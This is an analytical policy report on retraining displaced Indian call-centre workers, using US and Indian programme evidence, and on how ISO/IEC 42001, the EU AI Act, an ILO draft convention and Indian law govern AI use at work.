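These are unusually good results for training programmes. The employment gains mostly faded within a few years as the comparison groups also found work, but the earnings gains lasted because participants had moved into better-paid jobs. At Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT jobs, participants gained $28,661 in earnings over five years for a net cost of $4,459.

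Besides teaching, the programmes select applicants, prepare them for working life, find them jobs and stay in touch with them and their employers afterwards. Katz and colleagues tested whether the teaching matters by studying a change at two WorkAdvance providers, which at first tried to place people in jobs straight away and later trained more of them first. The results suggest that the training is an important part of the effect, though the providers may also have improved with experience. A good design doesn't guarantee success, since St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance provider, followed the same model and barely raised earnings.

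Year Up's funding model could also suit India. Employers cover 59% of the cost, about $16,700 per person, by paying for interns, and participants receive a weekly allowance throughout. This works as long as the interns are useful, but if AI does most of their routine work, employers will be less willing to pay, for the same reason that they hire fewer freshers.

None of this shows that the same training would help Meena. Year Up's participants are young people starting their careers, and the other programmes mainly serve poor adults, most of whom were out of work when they joined. Few had a steady career before, so a modest office job could be a large improvement. The programmes also rejected applicants who lacked motivation or basic skills, whereas a pathway for displaced workers has to accept people regardless of either. All the participants started before ChatGPT existed, and many trained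 for junior IT and finance jobs that AI now threatens.

### Retraining people who have lost their jobs

General retraining has a weaker record. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes the largest trial, which covered two American programmes, one for adults in general and one for "dislocated workers". Dislocated workers include people who were laid off and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry, so they are the closest match to an Indian agent whose call centre has automated.

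The researchers randomly divided more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas into three groups. One could use only basic services such as job listings, another could also get personal help from staff, and the third could get both personal help and money for training. Over 30 months, access to personal help raised earnings by $3,300–7,100 per person, or 7–20%, depending on the data source. Mathematica found that also offering access to training money had no positive effect.

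The finding about training isn't conclusive, because many people who were refused the programmes' money got training elsewhere. If training raised earnings by $2,000 a year, and 45% of one group trained compared with 35% of the other, the average difference between the groups would be only $200, which is hard to tell from chance. Unemployment was also around 8% when most people joined the trial, so there were fewer jobs to train for. The main results combine displaced workers with other adults.

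Still, the result for personal help matters for India because an adviser who knows local employers costs less than a course and helps people sooner, before they have spent their savings. A pathway could reasonably offer everyone an adviser and reserve training for people with a particular job in mind.

In newer research, Jacobs and Canedy examined whether retraining moves people away from work that machines can do. They used over 23 million records for 2017–2023 from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American scheme. Among participants whose records had enough job information, 45% had returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. Only about 5% of participants received any training. Of those who did, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% had moved to a job with less routine mental work.

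The training may account for little of the rise in participants' pay, because people often enrol just after their income has fallen, and it would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The data on outcomes also leave out people who didn't find work, which makes the scheme look better than it is. Apprenticeships had the best results and older participants did worse, but these comparisons don't prove that the type of training or the participants' age caused the differences.

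Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*. They compared trainees in the same scheme with similar people who received only help with their job search. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because they moved to less exposed occupations. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that customer service representatives were among the most common trainees from exposed jobs, so this study is the most relevant evidence for BPO workers.

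The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most people in Jacobs and Canedy's records had no training, and the researchers measured how routine a job was, not how exposed it was to AI. Hyman and colleagues looked at the small group who trained. These people may have been more determined than the rest, and matching can't fully correct for that. The gains in an earlier version of their study, by Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025), came mostly from recent years when employers were short of workers, whereas Indian employers have plenty of applicants for most jobs.

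The earlier version found that trainees from exposed occupations who aimed for jobs that involve a lot of AI gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Learning AI may therefore not be the best option for every displaced worker. Someone like Meena may do better by going to the hospital than by taking a course in writing prompts.

### India's national skills scheme

PMKVY is mainly for young people entering work, not displaced mid-career workers, but its results are the best indication of how well India could run a large retraining programme. Of the 5.6 million people certified through its short courses and special projects, 41% (about 2.3 million) found placements, according to PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary*.

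The true figure may be lower. Deccan Herald's *CAG finds glaring loopholes in implementation of Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojna* (2025) reports that the auditor found irregularities in some training partners' placement claims. The scheme also lacked a proper system for finding and verifying the people it was meant to help, and enrolled some who didn't meet its age, education or experience requirements.

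Chettri (2025), in *PMKVY*, gives further details from the audit. In two phases of the scheme, 94% of the records lacked valid bank details, and 3.4 million people missed a payment they were due. The fourth phase certified more than 100,000 people who were under age. A pathway needs valid bank details to pay people every month while they train, and contact details to find them again two years later. PMKVY had no policy for keeping contact details.

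Even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure what a course achieves, because some trainees would have found work without it. If 35 of every 100 PMKVY trainees would have done so, the courses put only six more per 100 in work. At 18,200 rupees per trainee, each placement costs about 44,000 rupees, but each additional job would cost about 300,000. The actual number who would have found work anyway is unknown, because the scheme has no comparison group.

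In *Learning and Earning* (2017), Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani studied a six-month course in stitching and tailoring for women in poor parts of Delhi. A lottery decided who got a place. Those who won one were six percentage points more likely to be employed and earned 150% more than the others, though from a very low starting point. The gains were still there a year later. Training can work in India, but these women were mostly new to paid work, and some used the skill to work for themselves.

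Another experiment suggests a cheap way to improve training. Bhaskar Chakravorty and colleagues, in *Can Information about Jobs Improve the Effectiveness of Vocational Training?* (2024), studied young trainees in a national scheme for the rural poor. Randomly chosen training groups received two sessions of information about the jobs on offer, including the pay. Trainees in these groups were 17% more likely to stay in the jobs they got, apparently because those with unrealistic hopes dropped out earlier. A displaced call-centre agent has even more reason to want to know the starting wage before giving up four months' income to retrain.

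### What India offers and what it has only proposed

India already has large programmes that teach people about AI. The figures in the table are the government's own.

| Programme | What it offers | Budget | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| YUVA AI for All, launched in November 2025 | A free online course of about 4.5 hours | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Target of 10 million people |
| FutureSkills Prime | Online courses in AI and other digital skills | The government subsidises some courses | Over 1.8 million sign-ups and about 340,000 completions by 2025 |
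| IndiaAI FutureSkills | Support for students and local AI training labs | About 8.8 billion rupees over five years | 13,500 university students, plus users of the labs |
| PMKVY, fourth phase | Short vocational courses, including some on AI | 60 billion rupees for 2022–26 | Short courses open to ages 15–45 |

The first course teaches AI awareness, and most of the others suit students or people who want to get better at digital work. PMKVY trains people for a specific job, but doesn't replace their wages while they learn. A displaced worker who can live on savings could piece together a route to a new job from these programmes and the state's unemployment payments, but someone who supports a family would find it much harder.

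NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap recommends an India AI Talent Mission to teach AI throughout the education system, build a national system for retraining workers, and attract AI specialists to India. These aims will compete for money and attention. Universities and technology companies can lobby for courses and research posts, but laid-off call-centre agents have no comparable organisation to lobby for retraining. NITI Aayog only advises the government, so a ministry would have to adopt and fund the mission.

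The other proposal comes from an assessment of India's readiness for AI that UNESCO and the IndiaAI Mission published in February 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* describes a national platform that would map jobs at risk, identify new AI roles, and offer training routes, certificates and financial support. This is closer to a real pathway to new jobs than anything India runs now. The platform is still only a recommendation, and the article gives no budget, launch date or number of workers.

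Its priorities are also questionable. The assessment names manufacturing, logistics and gig work as examples of sectors with high automation, although the Indian evidence so far is clearer for call centres, data entry and junior IT work. The focus on new AI roles could send people into the kind of jobs where American trainees gained least. A platform that also listed vacancies for dialysis assistants and electricians would be more useful to most displaced workers.

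A pilot could test the idea cheaply. The government could choose a few cities where call centres are shrinking, offer the full pathway to half of the agents who apply, chosen by lottery, and give the rest an adviser. Two years later, it could use interviews and tax or provident fund records to compare the two groups' earnings. At Meena's costs, the pathway would cost about 150 million rupees for 2,000 agents.

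### If there are too few jobs

Training can't make up for a shortage of jobs. If 1,000 people train for 300 vacancies, better courses may change who gets a job, but 700 will still go without one. This is a serious problem in India, where Ahmed and colleagues found that much of the recent employment growth was in farm self-employment and low-skill work.

A training scheme can look successful even then. Katz and colleagues discuss an experiment in France by Bruno Crépon and others, who varied how many young job seekers in each area got help with their search. Where unemployment was high, those who got help partly took jobs from those who didn't. So the number of jobs a scheme really adds is

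people placed − people who would have found work anyway − other people they displaced.

With 41 placements, 35 people who would have found work anyway and four displaced competitors, a scheme that trains 100 people adds two jobs.

Supporters of training can fairly reply that in occupations with real shortages, trainees fill posts that would have stayed empty. If hospitals can't find dialysis assistants, for example, training more of them also benefits patients. Katz and colleagues think sector programmes displace fewer people for this reason. But a few thousand vacancies for assistants can't provide jobs for hundreds of thousands of agents. If jobs are scarce everywhere, the government has to increase demand for workers, for example by hiring more nurses and teachers. India has long guaranteed rural households some paid manual work each year, but has no national equivalent for cities.

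### If AI learns the new job too

The other objection is that AI may take over the new job soon after the worker has learned it. How much this matters depends on how quickly the training pays off. If AI replaced dialysis assistants three years after Meena qualified, she would have gained 144,000 rupees from training that cost 74,200. At a placement rate of 41%, the average trainee would have gained only about 59,000, less than the training cost. Uncertainty about AI therefore favours short courses with a job waiting at the end, and makes it harder to justify a three-year degree for somebody aged 45.

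Training providers can also change what they teach. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills in the following decade, and raised earnings substantially in trials of both versions. But the trials were about eight years apart, and providers may have less time than that to adapt to AI. Physical work with patients is probably safer than office work for now, although robots could eventually change that.

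Some displaced workers would benefit more from money than from a course. Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a job that pays less than their old one. If it covered half the difference for two years, Meena would get an extra 3,000 rupees a month while working at the shop. The total cost would be 72,000 rupees, almost the same as the full cost of her retraining. She would be certain to get the payments, but only for two years. With retraining, she could earn the hospital's higher wage for decades, but she might never get the job.

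Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that wage insurance in the United States may have helped people return to work sooner and raised their long-term earnings. It seems particularly suitable for older workers, who have less time to benefit from training. In India it would be hard to run for informal jobs, because the insurer needs to know what the new employer pays. A flat monthly payment for a limited time would be easier to administer, but it would give people less reason to take a job quickly.

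Daron Acemoglu would rather change the technology than only compensate workers for its effects. In a paper that IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reported in October, he argues that companies and AI developers keep each other focused on automation. Companies plan for it because they expect developers to sell them little else, and developers build it because they expect little demand for anything else. He proposes creating demand among companies for tools that complement workers, demonstrating that such tools work, making room for new business models, and investing in the infrastructure they need.

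India's governments could act on this through what they buy, because they run hospitals, schools and offices on a huge scale. For example, a state health department could order software that helps village health workers recognise dangerous symptoms, and publish the results so that private clinics could judge whether to buy it.

Acemoglu's proposal has limits. It is often hard to tell in advance whether a tool will complement workers or replace them, as with the AI assistants in call centres. Indian companies buy many of their AI models from abroad, so Indian policy has little influence on how developers design them. Meena needs an income next month, and better tools will take years to arrive even if Acemoglu's approach succeeds.

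## Common global rules for AI at work

Jagran reports Kamakoti's call for uniform rules worldwide in a single sentence, without mentioning who should write them, whether they should be binding, or whether he had workplaces in mind. At CeRAI's conclave a year earlier, he had asked for "regulations that protect society without stifling innovation", according to DT Next's *Voices for inclusive governance framework booms at IIT-M's AI conclave*. Most governments would agree with that goal, but their rules still differ.

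The institute does not seem to have developed the idea in anything it has published, including the white paper's three recommendations as Prokerala reports them. In November 2026 Kamakoti released another CeRAI paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026). Its title suggests it is about affordable AI rather than common rules.

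"Global standards" can mean voluntary technical standards, binding law or international labour standards. The table gives an example of each.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | ILO convention on platform work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Technical experts and national standards bodies | The European Parliament and EU governments | Governments, employers and workers from the ILO's member states |
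| Whom it binds | Companies that adopt it or promise it in a contract | Companies in the EU and some outside it | Countries that ratify it |
| What it asks of an employer | A documented system for managing AI risks | Oversight, records and disclosure when AI helps to hire or manage people | In the 2025 draft, explanations of automated decisions and review by a person |
| Status in late 2026 | In use since December 2023 | Main employment rules apply from December 2027 | Final vote scheduled for June 2026; not in force |

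### A voluntary standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A company that adopts it has to write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess how its AI systems could affect people, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Infosys obtained a certificate in 2024.

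The standard covers how a company manages AI, not how well the AI has to work. It sets no maximum error rate for software that screens job applicants and gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a client that wants a certified supplier should check that the certificate includes the hiring software.

A contract can make the standard compulsory in practice. If European clients buy only from certified call centres, a call centre in Chennai has to get a certificate or lose the work, although no Indian law requires one.

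### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the high-risk uses include tools for hiring and managing workers, such as software that sorts CVs. Emotion recognition in workplaces has been illegal since February 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, the ban stops a call centre from using software to track its agents' anger, but not its customers' anger.

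The high-risk category is broad. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Software that only converts CVs to a common format can be exempt. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, says the category also covers monitoring workers' performance and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits. Software that sends an angry caller to the agent with the best record of calming people down would probably be covered, while software that sends the caller to whichever agent is free probably would not. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, says in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* that the Commission presumes even shift-scheduling software is high-risk. The guidelines are a draft and are not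 binding.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, sets out what an employer that uses a high-risk system has to do:

- put someone with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system in charge of it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- use relevant and representative data, if the employer controls what goes in
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them
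- tell applicants and others when AI helps to make decisions about them
- report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities

People seriously harmed by such a decision can also demand a clear explanation of the AI's role in it, according to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules for employment to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law presumes that a company which follows an official EU standard meets the matching legal requirement, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption.

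Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the amendment also simplified some obligations for smaller organisations.

### International labour standards

The ILO is the only one of the three bodies where workers have their own votes. Each member country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. In June 2025 the ILO's annual conference decided to write a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on gig (platform) work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention normally takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so even one adopted on schedule could not be in force yet.

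The 2025 draft would require platforms to tell workers how they use automated systems to monitor workers and make decisions about them. A worker could ask for a written explanation of a decision that affected pay or access to work, and for a person to review a deactivation. This would help with the unexplained deactivations that gig workers described to CeRAI's researchers. Asianet Newsable reports that the researchers' study also led to proposals for a unified digital interface for workers, but riders would still need a law or contract to give them the right to a review.

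The convention would do little for most people in BPO, who are ordinary employees and not platform workers. The ILO text that fits them best is its non-binding 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data. The code advises employers not to base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing, and not to judge performance by electronic monitoring alone.

### India's own rules

India has so far preferred voluntary guidance to a law on AI. It had no dedicated AI law in September 2025, according to *India's fragmented landscape of AI regulation and governance* (Roy and Das Sarma, 2025). The India AI Governance Guidelines, released that November, advise the government to rely on existing laws for now and fill gaps where necessary. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". Balaraman Ravindran, the head of CeRAI at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted them.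 IIT Madras has therefore had more influence on India's flexible national approach than on the uniform global approach its director called for.

India's existing laws only partly cover AI at work. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but also lets employers process staff data for employment purposes without consent. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most requirements.

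India's four labour codes, in force since the same month, don't specifically regulate algorithmic management. The Code on Wages forbids gender discrimination in recruitment, which should apply whether a manager or a program rejects a woman. The Code on Social Security recognises platform workers and makes platforms contribute to their welfare, but doesn't entitle them to an explanation of an automated decision. Under the Industrial Relations Code, an employer must give notice before changing its equipment or methods in a way that is likely to lead to retrenchment, which could arguably include introducing a chatbot.

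States can go further. A 2025 Karnataka law requires platforms to tell gig workers about automated monitoring and decisions. Tamil Nadu, where Chennai is, has had a policy on safe and ethical AI since 2020, but it concerns public services.

More national rules may follow. Mathrubhumi's October 2026 article on AI and jobs lists two regulatory topics, deepfakes and a consultation paper on AI from the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. A consultation paper places no duties on employers.

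At the UN, India has argued for both common AI rules and national freedom to develop AI. ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance needs human oversight and that the UN is the right place to agree on it. Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that in September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every country's right to develop AI models that suit its own priorities. The two positions are compatible if the common rules cover how people use AI and leave countries free to build what they like, but they don't amount to a request for identical rules everywhere.

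### What CeRAI has contributed

CeRAI's most relevant work for employers is *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a discussion paper by Geetha Raju and Ravindran. CeRAI describes it as a blueprint for managing AI incidents in Indian conditions. Reporting could be especially useful in hiring, where each rejected applicant sees only one rejection. If six companies use the same software and each notices that it rejects nearly everyone with a gap in their CV, a shared database could reveal a fault that each company had mistaken for bad luck. But a company has little reason to report its own mistakes unless the law requires it to or protects it from blame.

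The centre has also released IndiCASA, a dataset for detecting stereotypes in language models in the Indian context, including stereotypes about caste. A uniform test could miss caste bias. For example, hiring software could pass a European test for bias by gender and ethnicity and still mark down applicants with surnames that Indians associate with a lower caste. CeRAI's tool for testing chatbots, which has more than 400 test cases, could help a call centre check a bot before using it with customers, but it wasn't designed to test hiring decisions.

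### A call centre in Chennai

Suppose a BPO firm in Chennai employs 800 agents who answer calls for an insurer in Frankfurt. It uses AI to rank job applicants and score its agents' calls. It also screens applicants for some of the insurer's own jobs in Germany.

*Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, describes a similar arrangement, in which an EU company contracts work to a company outside the EU that uses a high-risk AI system. The Act applies if the system's output is intended for use in the EU, so whether it covers the Chennai firm's work depends on where each result will be used. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* calls this rule novel and far-reaching.

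| Use of AI | Where people use the result | Whether the EU Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for jobs in Frankfurt | Frankfurt | Yes |
| Ranking applicants for the firm's own jobs in Chennai | Chennai | Probably not |
| Scoring agents for their supervisors in Chennai | Chennai | Probably not |
| Scoring agents so that the insurer can decide who stays on its account | Frankfurt | Arguably yes |

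The last case is hard because the rule's wording seems to cover it, but according to the recital, the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act and to protect people in the EU, and the agents are in India. A careful insurer would probably write the Act's duties into the contract anyway, since arguing about the recital later could cost more.

The same software could therefore reject applicants in Frankfurt and Chennai for jobs that involve talking to the same German customers, yet leave them with very different rights. From December 2027, the Frankfurt applicant must be told that AI was involved and may be able to demand an explanation. The applicant in Chennai probably couldn't demand to know whether AI was used or why it rejected them.

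If the insurer also requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the firm's certificate covers hiring, the firm has to assess the risks to both groups. It might check the software's rejections. Suppose the software rejects 4,500 of 5,000 applicants and a recruiter reviews 200 of the rejected applications, chosen at random. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours. If the recruiter would have invited 10 of those 200 applicants to an interview, the software has probably turned away around 225 suitable people. The standard doesn't require this check or set a limit on mistakes.

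The ILO's platform convention wouldn't cover the 800 agents. India has ratified the ILO's older convention against discrimination at work, but that binds the government and gives an agent no direct claim against the firm. Indian law still applies to the firm's own hiring and staff. If the software marked a woman down for her gender, she would have a case under the Code on Wages, but it would be hard to prove without a right to an explanation.

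### Uniform rules or local ones

The main argument for uniform rules is that countries might otherwise weaken protections to attract work. Suppose that informing agents, explaining decisions and reviewing them by hand adds 0.3 rupees to a minute of calls that costs 14. At 60,000 minutes per agent, the Chennai firm would spend 14.4 million rupees a year more than a rival in a country without such rules. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. But the extra cost is only about 2% of the price, and wages usually differ between countries by much more. Modest protections are therefore unlikely to drive many clients away, so India need not wait for the rest of the world before adopting them.

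Common rules would also make it easier to sell services abroad. A firm with clients in Germany, Britain and the United States could keep one set of records instead of three. This probably matters more to Indian BPO firms than to most companies, because they serve many foreign clients.

Complying with the EU AI Act could burden small firms more than large ones. The European Commission estimates that compliance costs €23,850–40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. If a firm had to pay this itself, it would spend €5–8 per worker if it had 5,000 workers, and roughly €480–810 per worker if it had 50. At 100 rupees to the euro, the amount for the smaller firm is two and a half to four months' pay for an agent on 20,000 rupees a month. Much of the cost probably falls on the software's supplier, who can spread it over many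 customers, but small employers still have to find someone qualified to oversee the system.

Labour markets differ too. A duty to inform workers' representatives is useful in a German company with a works council, but does little in a call centre whose workers have none. India has not ratified the ILO's two main conventions on forming unions and bargaining collectively. If India copied the European rule into its law without changing this, part of the rule would have no effect.

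Poorer countries also have limited influence over the rules. India has four votes at the ILO and takes part in ISO through its national standards body. It has no vote on EU law, which is the most likely of the three to change what the Chennai firm does. At the UN in September, Malaysia's foreign minister objected to poorer countries hosting data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere", an objection that could also apply to poorer countries that host call centres.

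A common minimum seems better than identical rules. It would be useful in both Frankfurt and Chennai to tell people that AI is assessing them, explain the result and let a person correct it. India could add its own tests for caste bias. Even within the EU, Article 2(11) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

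None of these rules by itself determines how many jobs AI displaces. The Chennai firm could follow all of them and still replace its 800 agents with a chatbot. Most of the EU Act's duties towards workers would then no longer matter to the firm, because it would have no agents to monitor. An ordinary customer-service bot isn't usually high-risk, so the main remaining duty would be to tell callers that they are talking to AI. Rules that make it more expensive to manage workers with AI could even give employers a small extra reason to replace those workers. India's notice requirement could at most delay such replacements. The Industrial Relations Code requires large factories, mines and plantations, but not call centres, to ask the government's permission before they retrench workers.
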